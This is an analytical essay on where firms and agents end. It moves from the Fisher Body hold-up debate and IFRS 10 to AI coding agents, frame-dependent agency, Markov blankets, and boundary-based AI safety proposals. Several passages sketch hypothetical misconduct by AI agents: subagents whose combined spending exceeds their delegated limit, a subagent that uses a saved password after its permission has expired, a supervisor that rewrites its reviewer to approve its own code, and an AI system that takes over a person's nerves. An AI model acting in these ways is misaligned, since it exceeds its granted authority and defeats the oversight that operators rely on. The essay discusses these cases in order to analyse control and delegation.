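For many years, the standard example of hold-up was the car-body maker Fisher Body. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian used it in 1978 to show why a company might buy its supplier. General Motors (GM) had agreed to buy its bodies from Fisher at cost plus a profit margin. According to the standard account, Fisher raised its profits by using inefficient methods and putting its plants far from GM's, and GM ended the problem by buying the company in 1926. Klein (2000) defends this account in *Fisher-General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*. He argues that the contract worked well for more than five years, until GM suddenly needed far more bodies and Fisher failed to invest in a plant near GM's factories in Flint, Michigan.

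Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, calls the story factually incorrect. In 1926 GM bought the 40 percent of Fisher's shares that it did not already own. According to Truth on the Market's *Klein v. Coase III* (2007), Coase later argued that the hold-up never happened, because Fisher had neither put its plants in the wrong places nor adopted inefficient methods. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, also reject the standard account. They point out that GM had bought 60 percent of Fisher in 1919 and find that the two companies trusted each other before the merger. Organizations and Markets' *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006) summarizes two other explanations for the purchase, that it helped the companies coordinate production and inventories and that it helped them learn from each other.

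*Ben Klein's Reply to Coase* (2007), a blog post by another economist, Peter Klein, quotes a new paper in which Benjamin Klein defends his position and dates the hold-up to 1922. Since the contract dated from 1919, this seems to be at least two years earlier than in his 2000 account. The new date may be a correction based on better evidence, but it makes it harder to explain why GM waited until 1926 to buy the rest of its supplier.

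GM already owned 60 percent of Fisher, so it was not simply absorbing an outside supplier. If Klein is right that Fisher held GM up by refusing to build plants near Flint, then GM's share did not let it decide where Fisher built. That would mean a company can own most of another without controlling the decisions it cares about.

### An accountant's test of control

Accountants need a working rule for this, because a company that controls others has to publish accounts for the whole group as if it were a single business. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements*, usually called IFRS 10, uses control to decide what belongs to the group. The standard has applied since 2013, according to IAS Plus' *IFRS 10 — Consolidated Financial Statements*. As IFRS Community's *Consolidated Financial Statements (IFRS 10)* explains, an investor controls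 another company if it meets three conditions:

- It has power over the company.
- It is exposed to variable returns from its involvement, or has rights to them, so that it gains or loses as the company does well or badly.
- It can use its power to affect those returns.

Someone who runs an investment fund for a small fixed fee has power over the fund but little stake in how it performs. IFRS Library's *IFRS 10* (2025) explains that a person who exercises decision-making rights on someone else's behalf does not control the company. Moore Global's *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* adds that decision makers are more likely to be acting for themselves the larger and more variable their pay is compared with the expected returns. A shareholder with no vote has a stake but no power. Only one investor can control a company, though several can share in its returns.

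The boundary of a corporate group moves much like the boundary of a self defined by control. The parent includes a company in its accounts from the day it gains control until the day it loses it, and must reassess whether it has control whenever the facts change. But IFRS 10 requires a stake as well as power, so it is closer to Dennett's slogan about what you control *and* care for. Hart and Moore separate the two, noting that a firm can get a share of another's profits by contract and needs to buy the other's assets only if it wants control.

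The accounting test would place a coding agent's rented server and subagents in the operator's group. The agent directs them with the operator's permission, but the operator takes the profits and losses. An agent that kept what its subagents earned and spent the money on more servers would have both power and a stake, although the standard was not written for investors that are programs.

### Buying a service or running a subagent

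AI agents could make markets much cheaper to use. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to reduce the cost of searching, communicating and making contracts. In slides for a talk on the same work, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) note that many transaction costs are labour costs, because somebody has to compare the offers and read the terms. But agents may also cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. For example, a supplier might receive a thousand requests for quotes from agents that lose nothing by asking. Shahidi and colleagues therefore leave open whether people will be better off overall.

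Researchers disagree about how this would affect the size of firms. *The Headless Firm* (2026) suggests that firms may shrink as markets become cheaper to use, but unevenly, because a company's records and rules can keep parts of its work tied together. *Going Headless?* (2026) considers companies that sell complete AI products for fields such as law and accounting. Their customers used to buy the whole product because assembling the parts themselves was too much trouble, but an agent might now assemble them cheaply. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) gives reasons to expect larger firms. Agents may also make it cheaper to coordinate work inside a firm, and a firm that improves one agent can copy the improvement to all the others.

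Coase raised the same issue about the telephone. The telephone would make firms larger by reducing the cost of directing distant work, but smaller if it reduced the cost of using markets even more. The arguments about AI agents are mostly theoretical and don't establish which cost will fall further. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 article in *California Management Review* which argues that agents will move the boundaries of firms without removing the reason for having them.

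A coding agent makes this choice on a smaller scale:

| What the coding agent does | What it controls | What it doesn't control |
|---|---|---|
| Hires another company's testing agent | Which jobs it offers; whether it hires the agent again | The model, instructions and records that the other company uses |
| Runs a subagent on a rented model | The subagent's instructions, files and tools; when it stops | The model's weights, price and availability |
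| Runs a subagent whose weights it may change | All of the above, plus what it trains the subagent to do, if the training works | The operator's permissions; the hardware |

The arrangement in the top row could cause the same kind of trouble as the coal contract. If the agreement sets a price per file but doesn't name the testing model, the other company could switch to a cheaper one that misses more faults. A coding agent that runs its own subagent can choose the model itself. But AI agents might reduce the need to take over a tester by writing longer contracts that cover such decisions, or even the elaborate kind that Maskin and Tirole described.

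### What changes when workers are copies

Buying an asset gives a company less control if the company also depends on a particular person. Hart points out that a power company would gain little by buying the mine if only the current manager could run it, because the manager could still demand a huge raise before digging the better coal. In his view, people can't be controlled as fully as machines. A subagent is a worker that someone can own like a machine. Whoever has its weights can start another copy, so no single copy can gain bargaining power by refusing to work.

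Copies can also avoid the loss in the supplier example. The supplier didn't invest because it would have paid 6 to receive 5. A subagent that improves a testing script normally pays nothing itself, so its supervisor doesn't have to let it keep a share of the gain. If the same operator bears all the costs and receives all the benefits, it can compare the cost of 6 with the full gain of 10.

But the problem returns when people invest in a subagent. A small company might hesitate to spend $6 million developing a testing agent for one customer if the customer could take over the agent and keep half of a $10 million gain. The coding agent also faces a problem if all its subagents depend on a model rented from a single provider. It can easily replace one subagent, but the provider has the bargaining power of an indispensable mine manager.

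Copies don't always work towards the same end, either. If a supervisor tells one copy to finish quickly and another to find every fault, the two may work against each other. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that an agent can keep learning after a supervisor delegates a task to it, so its later behaviour may differ from the behaviour that led the supervisor to choose it. The paper draws on principal-agent theory, the study of people who act on others' behalf, in which monitoring reduces the losses from conflicting interests but does not eliminate them.

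Unlike an employer, a supervisor that can rewrite its subagents can change what they aim for. This could remove a conflict, but it could also remove a useful difference, as when merged cells share too much and lose their separate roles. For example, if a supervisor rewrites a reviewer to approve the supervisor's code, the reviewer no longer protects against bad code.

### Lost information and the cost of supervision

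Passing work between agents has costs even if they all want the same thing. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) calls these contextual transaction costs, and adds them up for each exchange:

CTC = w₁τ + w₂H + w₃C + w₄D + w₅V + w₆G

τ is the computation and delay, *H* is the handoff between agents, *C* is the information lost when one agent summarizes its work for another, *D* is drift in the meaning of the task, *V* is the work of checking results, and *G* is the overhead of governance. The weights *w* reflect how much each matters. Adding agents helps only while the benefits, such as specialization and parallel search, outweigh these drawbacks.

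Suppose dividing a search for a bug among five subagents saves 60 minutes, but briefing and checking each one takes 8. The coding agent saves 20 minutes overall. With ten subagents, the division might save 75 minutes but require 80 minutes of briefing and checking, so the coding agent would do better to work alone. Coase's manager stops adding transactions for the same reason. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) applies this reasoning inside a single AI system. It limits its proposed system to five modules that compete for resources, because the overhead of running a competition among too many modules would outweigh the value of the information it produced.

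An agent still faces these problems when it uses copies of itself. If a coding agent starts a new copy after working on a bug for an hour, the copy has the same weights but knows only what the agent passes on about that hour. A short summary may leave out an important detail, while the full record takes time and computation to read.

Taking over a subagent can make it easier to supervise. Grossman and Hart assume that buying a supplier does not by itself give the customer new information, because the customer could also negotiate the right to inspect an independent supplier. They allow an exception when the right to inspect comes with ownership. This exception may be important for AI agents, because a coding agent that runs its own subagents may be able to read everything they wrote and every command they ran, whereas an outside company may send only the finished work.

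Someone still has to read the records. The coding agent could start more copies to do it, just as an owner can hire another manager. But each new supervisor adds a handoff, and copies of the same model may all miss the same fault. Supervision therefore limits the growth of a group of subagents even when the supervisors take little compute to run.

### Passing authority down a chain

A coding agent that directs subagents also has to give them permission to act. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write that delegation between agents transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up tasks, and that it requires clear roles and ways for the parties to establish trust.

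*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates delegation from ownership. In its example, Alice owns an agent called AgentX, is accountable for it, and gives it a digital credential to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission ends automatically, and she can revoke it sooner if the agent misbehaves. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds other limits. An employee might let an agent read her email only inside the company's network. A rule might cap how many times agents can pass a permission on, or several people might have to approve it. The system keeps checking the chain of permissions while the agents run.

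*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* includes the rule that a subagent may not receive more authority than the agent that delegates to it. If the rule is applied to each subagent separately, the subagents can still exceed that agent's authority together. For example, a coding agent that may spend $500 could give ten subagents a limit of $500 each, allowing them to spend $5,000 in total. To prevent this, the coding agent has to divide its allowance among them, or the system has to keep a running total of spending.

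Limiting an agent's authority also doesn't necessarily limit what it controls. If a server checks only a password and a subagent has saved it, the subagent can still log in after its permission expires. A coding agent that directs the subagent would then control what runs on the server, although neither agent is authorized to use it.

A company can also be responsible for work that it uses but did not direct. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that agents make it cheaper to buy work from outside, but that someone still has to evaluate the result and take responsibility for it. If three outside agents write, test and approve a bank's software, the bank may control none of their work, but it still has to answer to its customers when a payment goes missing.

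## Whether an agent's boundary depends on who draws it

Accountants can agree on where a corporate group ends because a standard specifies which test to apply, but no such standard exists for agents in general. An agent's boundary can depend on what the agent is doing, as in the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a man with a stick. While the man taps his way along a dark path, he feels the ground at the stick's far end, and we can describe the stick as part of him. If he stops and turns the stick over in his fingers, he feels the stick itself, which is now an object in his surroundings.

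If a man's boundary depends on how we describe him, the claim that an agent grows with its power might only be about our descriptions. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that whether something is an agent at all depends on choices an observer makes beforehand, which they call a reference frame.

### Four choices behind a single agent

Abel and colleagues start from a common definition of an agent as something that steers outcomes towards a goal. They divide this definition into four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that nobody can check any of these conditions without first making a choice that the system doesn't settle. Since an agent has to meet all four, whether something is an agent also depends on those choices.

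Abel and colleagues point out that we can plausibly include Bohr's stick within the agent's boundary or leave it out. Similarly, we can draw a learning program's boundary around its whole neural network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers of the network. Someone might object that a question about the man and a question about the man with his stick are different questions, so it is no surprise that they have different answers. Abel and colleagues allow that the boundary may be special in this way, but they think the other three conditions also depend on a frame.

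A test for the source of an action depends on which variables the researcher includes, although the source seems easier to settle. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, we could call falling over an action of the wall, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. When a bird flaps its wings, the action seems to start in the bird. Testing for this difference requires a causal model, which is a list of variables with arrows showing which ones affect which. A model that includes only the wind and the bird's position has no variable for the bird's decision to flap, so the test can't trace the action to that decision.

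The last two conditions raise similar problems. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees behaves as if its goal were to output 20 degrees, so we need a rule for deciding which goals are meaningful. A program that follows a fixed rule changes its output whenever its input changes, so whether it adapts depends on whether a change in behaviour means a change in the output or a change in the rule.

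Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of a frame to future work. But they draw on earlier technical results for the boundary and the source of action.

### Moving a step across the boundary

Programs that learn to play video games often shrink each image of the screen before passing it to a neural network. We can treat the shrinking as part of the game, so that the agent observes the small picture, or as part of the agent, which then observes the full screen. The code is the same either way, but Jiang (2019) shows in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that some basic quantities in reinforcement learning depend on which we choose.

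In a version of Jiang's smallest example, a game shows screen A or screen B equally often, and the player has only one button. Pressing it earns 1 on screen A and 0 on screen B. Shrinking the image removes the only difference between the two screens. The value function gives the average reward the agent can expect after each observation.

| Where we place the shrinking | What the agent observes | True value | What the program predicts |
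|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | Screen A or screen B | 1 for A, 0 for B | 0.5 for both |
| In the environment | One small picture | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The program predicts 0.5 in both rows because it fits the same rewards to the same small pictures. That prediction is exactly right if the shrinking belongs to the environment, but wrong by 0.5 on every screen if it belongs to the agent. A standard theorem converts the average squared error *e* into a guarantee about reward. In this example, with unlimited data, it guarantees at least

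0.5 − 2√e

With *e* = 0, the guarantee equals the program's average reward, 0.5. With *e* = 0.25, it falls to −0.5, which is useless because no reward in the game is below 0. Jiang's remedy is to prove guarantees from assumptions only about quantities an observer can calculate by averaging ordinary data, so that the guarantees hold wherever the boundary is drawn.

If the game has two buttons, the best possible score can also depend on the boundary. Suppose the left button gives a reward of 1 on screen A and the right button gives 1 on screen B. An agent that observes the full screen could get 1 every time, while one that observes only the shrunken image can average no more than 0.5. The program always shrinks the image, so it averages 0.5 wherever we draw the boundary. The average reward of a fixed policy does not depend on the boundary, because we can measure it by running the policy many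 times.

Some algorithms do behave differently depending on where the boundary is drawn. A planning program that tries out several moves has to return to the current situation before each trial. If it restores the computer's entire memory, including the random-number generator, simulated dice fall the same way every time. If it instead replays its earlier observations and actions, the dice may fall differently. Choosing the boundary therefore means choosing how to build the program. Jiang shows that a planner whose trials in effect reveal the coming dice rolls can give demonstrations that are useless to a learner that sees only the screen.

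*Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) considers environments that contain another learning agent. Suppose two robots can open a heavy door only by pushing together. If the second robot pushes 90 percent of the time, the first robot's push opens the door with probability 0.9. If the second robot then learns to spend half its time elsewhere, the probability falls to 0.5. The physical rules are the same as before, so the agent's world has changed only if we draw the agent's boundary around the first robot alone, rather than around both.

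Malenfant proves that treating the partner as part of the environment leaves the first robot's average reward the same, provided the partner doesn't change its policy during an episode. Malenfant says the boundary moves when the partner learns. In the door example, the partner's learning changes what the first robot can rely on, but the line between the robots stays where it was. If control requires success at least 80 percent of the time, the door is no longer part of the first robot's control-defined self.

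### Finding an agent by changing its world

In these examples, we already know which part of the system is supposed to be the agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to find this out by experiment. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if changing the consequences of its actions would change its policy. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change the price if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive. Their test reverses the method behind Liu's mask, which is to change an agent's actions and look for effects in the world.

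Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. It chooses left or right, and 75 percent of the time it moves in that direction. Otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The experimenters then change one fact at a time and keep each change in place for many trials so that the mouse can learn.

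| Experiment | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance after choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| The cheese is on the right only 10 percent of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| The mouse goes the way it chose only 25 percent of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| The mouse gets cheese half the time, wherever it ends up | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

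If the mouse switches to the left in the middle two experiments, its choice depends on the consequences, so the algorithm labels the choice a decision. In the last experiment, the mouse's position no longer affects whether it eats, and the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese, so the algorithm labels getting the cheese, not the position, as the goal. The algorithm then groups connected decisions and goals into a single agent.

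Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right agents under strong assumptions. They assume, for example, that the agents always choose what is best for them, and that the experimenters can change every relevant mechanism in a way that the agents can learn about. A real mouse would not always choose what is best for it, and few real systems would allow the experiments.

The result also depends on how much of a system's history the experimenters include. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same applies to a program that stops learning after training, although a coding agent with fixed weights might still pass the test by itself if it changed its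 commands after reading that a tool now worked differently.

An agent's boundary also depends on which variables the model includes. In one common design for a learning program, a component called the critic predicts how much reward each action will earn, and another called the actor picks the action the critic rates highest. If the model includes variables for the critic's predictions, the algorithm finds two agents, because the critic aims for accurate predictions and the actor aims for high ratings. A coarser model that omits some of these variables is also accurate, but it shows a single agent seeking reward. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, the abstract of a later version, adds the condition that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

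### Markov blankets as tools and as edges

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that researchers use the term "Markov blanket" for two different things. This challenges the view that a Markov blanket avoids these choices because statistical independence is a mathematical fact.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket for networks whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which. A variable's blanket contains its parents (the variables with arrows pointing to it), its children (the variables it points to), and its children's other parents. Suppose that either rain or a sprinkler can wet a lawn. The blanket of "rain" then includes the lawn and the sprinkler. The sprinkler is included because if the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, it must have rained. Anyone who knows the values of all the variables in the blanket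 can ignore the rest of the network when estimating whether it rained. Bruineberg and colleagues call this a Pearl blanket. It is part of the statistician's model, and a model with different variables would have different blankets.

A Friston blanket, named after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is supposed to be a real edge between an organism and its surroundings. Friston's best-known example is a simulated "primordial soup" in which particles drift through a thick fluid and affect one another at short range until they form a blob. He looked for a blanket in the blob by recording which particles affected which at the end of the run and treating the record as a network. The record included electrochemical effects but not mechanical ones, and it describes a lasting structure only if the soup had settled by then. Counting different effects or recording them at a different time might have put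 the edge somewhere else.

Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that neither kind of blanket can settle on its own where an organism or a mind ends. Pearl blankets are well understood but don't show where things really end. Friston blankets might, but only with extra assumptions about how the model relates to the world, and those assumptions would then do more than the blankets to determine the boundary.

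Other philosophers replied in the same journal issue. One of the strongest replies is that we shouldn't expect a general theory of agents to pick out a single boundary, and that needing extra assumptions doesn't make a boundary arbitrary or unreal. This is close to Clark's view that people keep redrawing their own blankets. Another reply concerns what a blanket is made of. The particles in an animal's skin disperse long before the animal dies, so a blanket made of particular particles can't be what keeps the animal in existence. But a blanket could consist of parts defined by their function, such as "the outer layer of skin", whichever particles form it at the time.

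Both replies make it easier to believe in real blankets, but under either one the mathematics alone can't determine the boundary, because someone still has to decide which functional parts to use.

### An agent that moves

Functional parts also matter in an objection about agents that move, which Sam Eisenstat raised and Abram Demski (2023) presented in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* gives a version in which the variables are the physical properties of small regions of space and time.

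In a simple example, a robot stands in the middle of a tiled floor and rolls towards the first noise it hears. The model has one variable for the contents of each tile at each moment, and we want a set of variables that encloses the robot and nothing else. If the set includes the tiles on the left a minute from now, it will enclose empty floor whenever the robot goes right, but if it leaves them out, it will miss the robot whenever it goes left. Waiting to see where the robot goes doesn't help, because a blanket describes the probabilities in the model before anyone learns the variables' values. Only an agent that stays still or moves predictably avoids the problem, and almost everything we call an agent responds to its surroundings.

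If we instead give the model a single variable for the robot's state, wherever the robot is, we have already identified the robot as one thing and don't need a blanket to find it.

John Wentworth answered that this idea of a blanket is too narrow. A blanket can be any quantity that makes the inside independent of the outside, not just a fixed set of the model's basic variables. For example, it can be a quantity we calculate from all the tiles together, such as the temperature of the robot's surface. The surface temperature keeps its meaning as the robot moves, although different tiles determine it at different times.

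Demski marked *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* "no longer endorsed" and explained in a later note that its argument had needlessly assumed that a blanket must relate nicely to a causal model. But he also pointed out that under Wentworth's answer, a quantity calculated from the whole floor may have no clear place among the causal arrows between tiles. This makes it harder to say which parts of the blanket are inputs and which are outputs, a distinction that Andrew Critch's proposal for AI boundaries relies on. Another commenter suggested adding a higher-level model and requiring every intervention on the tiles to match an intervention on the higher-level variables.

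Wentworth agreed that the simplest version of the idea lacks something about where the agent is. Eisenstat's argument shows that blankets can follow a moving agent only if someone chooses or finds variables that move with it.

### Searching recordings for agents

In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, Gunnar Zarncke tries to find such variables in unlabeled recordings. He worries that people may overlook a powerful agent if it is spread across many machines or otherwise doesn't look like an agent. He accepts that no real boundary is perfectly sealed, since an agent that received nothing from outside could not learn. His method therefore allows a small leak, ε, the amount of information that the inside and outside may still share once the blanket is known.

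The program first discards variables that hardly change. It groups the rest by how much information they share and tests whether each group has a blanket that leaks no more than ε. If the test fails, it tries again with fewer, larger groups. When a set of groups passes, the program sorts each group's variables into inputs, outputs and internal states.

Zarncke ran the program on simulated machines with simple controllers. Its mistakes are informative:

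- Machines that interact or share resources quickly merge into one agent, because they are not independent of each other.
- Machines that do exactly the same thing also count as one. A field of solar panels that all respond to the sun in the same way would be a single agent.
- If the recording omits a common cause of several variables, the program may draw the boundaries in the wrong place.

The coding agent and its subagents could trigger all three. They exchange messages, they may be copies that respond alike, and a recording might leave out the operator who instructs them all. Kenton and colleagues' experiments could help to separate them. For example, if one solar panel's motor started to turn the wrong way, a controller that adapted would correct that panel and leave the others alone. Zarncke similarly says that people check whether something is an agent by prodding it, but his program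 works only from recordings.

He also notes that the method needs a lot of data, becomes very slow as the number of variables grows, and doesn't yet find agents in real-world data. The program isn't given a boundary, but a person still chooses ε, what to record and how long to record it. *Learning to See Agents*, a Harvard thesis, starts even earlier, with raw perceptual data, because existing models of how people perceive agents work from simplified symbols.

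### The rented server again

To say what the coding agent controls on its server, a person has to specify the agent's options (as in Garrabrant's Cartesian frames), how long it has to act, and which failures to ignore. The agent may be unable to install anything on the server in one second, but it may be able to replace all the software there in ten minutes, if we ignore the chance that the provider has an outage.

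Where we draw a blanket depends on the variables and time scale we choose. Besides the blanket of text around the language model, we could draw a larger one around the model and the server, made of everything that passes between them and the rest of the world. Both meet the definition, so we need another reason to choose one as the agent's boundary. Zarncke's method relies on how closely the variables are related, which changes with the time scale. From one millisecond to the next, the model's calculations have almost nothing to do with the server's disk, but over a working day, the agent's commands change what is on the disk, which comes back in the agent's prompts.

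The two approaches disagree most clearly when what an agent *could* do differs from what it has done.

| System | Does the agent control it? | Would a recording link it closely to the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| A server it works on all day | Yes, within the provider's limits | Probably |
| A server it can use but never has | Yes | No |
| Another company's data feed, which it reads all day but can't change | No | Probably, because its actions follow the feed |
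| A server it used all week, just after losing the password | No | Yes, until new data outweigh the old |

The test of control is the right one for estimating how much damage a hijacked agent could do, because a server it controls but doesn't use is as dangerous as one it uses. A researcher who has only a recording of an unfamiliar system can't apply this test, because the recording doesn't show the options that weren't taken. Statistical links are a reasonable place to start in that case.

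### Why relative doesn't mean arbitrary

Abel and colleagues describe the choices that make up a frame as arbitrary, but the comparison with physics, where reference frames are most familiar, suggests otherwise. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour through a train travelling at 100 is moving at 105 relative to the ground. Both speeds are equally valid, and anyone who states a frame can calculate the speed in it and convert it to the other. The comparison is only partial, because nobody has worked out general rules for converting between descriptions of agents. However, Jiang's result about fixed policies shows that some facts remain the same when the boundary moves.

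A frame can also lead to false predictions. Kenton and colleagues discuss a plausible-looking diagram of an actor-critic system that treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as a mechanism. It implies that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings or its reward. The system is trying to influence both, so the diagram is wrong, unlike the accurate one-agent and two-agent models.

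In another of their examples, two observers could disagree only because they haven't stated their whole frame. A system that recommends videos may learn to push people towards extreme opinions, because their clicks are then easier to predict. To prevent this, some researchers proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's *original* opinions. According to their diagram, the system then has no incentive to change users' opinions. But suppose the designers built the model from records of what people clicked after watching the recommended videos. Shifts in opinion would then affect the model's predictions, and so affect what the system learns to recommend. The same diagram fits both cases, and the observers' disagreement ends once they say how the designers built the model.

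Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, following Dennett's argument that we should treat something as having goals when doing so is useful. Treating the broken thermostat as having the goal "output 20 degrees" lets us predict nothing more than we could from knowing it is stuck at 20. But if we treat a working thermostat as having the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, we can predict that the heater will come on if someone opens a window in winter.

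Prediction doesn't settle every case. In Jiang's game, the program presses the same buttons whether or not we count the shrinking as part of it, so we can choose whichever description is more convenient. People could abuse that freedom when the answer matters. After an accident, an operator might say that its agent only produces text, while an investigator counts every server the agent could log in to as part of it. Each description is accurate in its own frame. The operator and investigator can still agree on whether the agent had the password, how long it had it and what it could have done in that time.

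## Proposals that AI systems respect the boundaries of others

Some AI safety researchers have proposed protecting people with rules that require AI systems to respect boundaries. An operator and an investigator can draw an agent's boundary in different places and still agree on which passwords it had, but these rules leave less room for disagreement because the same act may cross one boundary and happen entirely inside another. If an AI system's boundary grows to include whatever it controls, the system might also seem able to escape the rules by taking control of the people it was supposed to respect.

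### Viscera, actions, perceptions and environment

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch gives a mathematical definition of a boundary. He divides the world at each moment into four parts, illustrated here with a woman working at a desk:

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Viscera, *V* | The inside of the system | Her thoughts and organs |
| Active boundary, *A* | Features that the viscera mainly control | Her speech and hand movements |
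| Passive boundary, *P* | Features that the environment mainly controls | The signals in her eyes and ears |
| Environment, *E* | Everything else | The desk, her computer, other people |

If the boundary were perfect, the environment could affect her thoughts and actions only through what she perceives, and her thoughts could affect the environment only through what she does. Critch measures how far a real system falls short of this with two quantities, infiltration and exfiltration:

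Infil = Agg I( Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfil = Agg I( Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

Here I(X ; Y | Z) is the number of bits of information that X and Y share for someone who already knows Z. Infiltration is the information the environment provides about the system's next inner state and action, beyond what the system's own state and perceptions provide. An implant that stimulates the woman's brain by remote control adds infiltration, but a lamp that shines in her eyes does not, because its light reaches her brain through *P*. Exfiltration is information flowing in the other direction, as when a device reads her thoughts before she expresses them.

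Agg stands for a way of combining all the time steps, such as taking the average or the maximum. The choice can greatly change the measured infiltration. If an AI system takes over someone's hand to sign a contract in one step out of a million, and this causes one bit of infiltration, the average is a millionth of a bit and the maximum is one bit.

In Critch's definition, a living system also has to make decisions that maintain this division. He represents these decisions as a rule that takes the system's present viscera, actions and perceptions and gives probabilities for its next viscera and actions. The rule describes the decisions the system makes, whether or not they are good. It stays accurate only if infiltration remains small, the system avoids choices that would destroy it, and the environment remains hospitable enough for the system to survive.

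### Opening a boundary without violating it

Living things sometimes let others cross their boundaries. Critch gives the example of two paramecia, single-celled organisms called Alex and Bailey, which open their membranes to exchange DNA. Alex does not violate Bailey's boundary if Alex leaves Bailey's decision process working and that process leads Bailey to open up. If Alex pierced Bailey's membrane instead, the same DNA might get in, but Bailey's decision process would have played no part.

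A violation therefore requires more than infiltration. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, which explains Critch's definition for a wider audience, drops this condition and defines a violation as any infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. That version is easier to calculate, but it would count both surgery and a knife attack as violations.

Critch suspects that groups of very different living systems tend to develop rules for respecting boundaries. He reasons that strangers can agree more easily on boundaries, which they can describe in terms of information and causation, than on one another's tastes. He calls this speculation, though he thinks there may be a theorem behind it. Even if he is right, a norm that emerges among organisms of similar strength might not survive when one party becomes far more powerful than the rest.

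### Checking plans against human boundaries

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, wanted to use boundaries to test an AI system's plans. In January 2023, his favourite goal for such a system was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", as quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023). He thought this goal was less ambitious than teaching a machine human values, and less unnatural than building one that always accepts correction.

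In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), Dalrymple proposes keeping a highly capable AI system in a sealed computer and letting out only its plans for limited tasks over a limited time. Each plan would need a proof that it met certain safety criteria, and a separate program would check the proof. One criterion is that the plan does not violate "the natural boundaries of humans". The AI system would not have to care about people for this to work.

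In a dialogue with Chris Lakin, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), Dalrymple says he hopes to use boundaries to express mathematically the rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He agrees that boundaries would not be enough for safety, since people also need things like clean air and water, which the specification would have to list separately.

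The test would also forbid some help. According to the 2023 compilation, an AI system that had to stay outside a person's boundary probably could not cure cancer, because cancer grows inside it. The system could still protect people from violence and pandemics, because those come from outside.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Dalrymple co-wrote, ranks safety specifications on a scale. Level 0 is no specification, Level 2 is ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets, and Level 7 would encode everything that people might want in every situation. A ban on boundary violations is meant to fall between Levels 2 and 7. It would be precise enough for a proof without requiring a complete theory of what people want.

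Dalrymple went on to direct a research programme at ARIA, a British government research funder. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the consequences of another system's actions and keep that system within agreed limits. A specification of these limits might require, for example, that a formally defined kind of harm be unlikely.

The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he would focus on tools for mathematical proof instead of training specialized models to use them. His leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a proof that it works. He later became a technical advisor, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann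 judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Her example of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. The thesis doesn't mention human boundaries, so the programme has kept Dalrymple's method of checking proofs but not this criterion.

### One bit from a person

A small example lets us calculate what happens when an AI system absorbs part of a person. At each step, a woman chooses 0 or 1 at random. Even someone who knew her full present state could only guess her next choice, and knowing the state of the environment would not help, so infiltration is zero. Then an AI system gains a direct link to the nerves that carry out her choice. At each step it generates a random bit, and one step later her choice equals that bit.

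Someone who knows only her state and perceptions still has one bit of uncertainty about her next choice. Someone who also knows the environment, which includes the AI system, has none. Writing H for uncertainty in bits,

Infil = H( Aₜ₊₁ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ ) − H( Aₜ₊₁ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ ) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit per step

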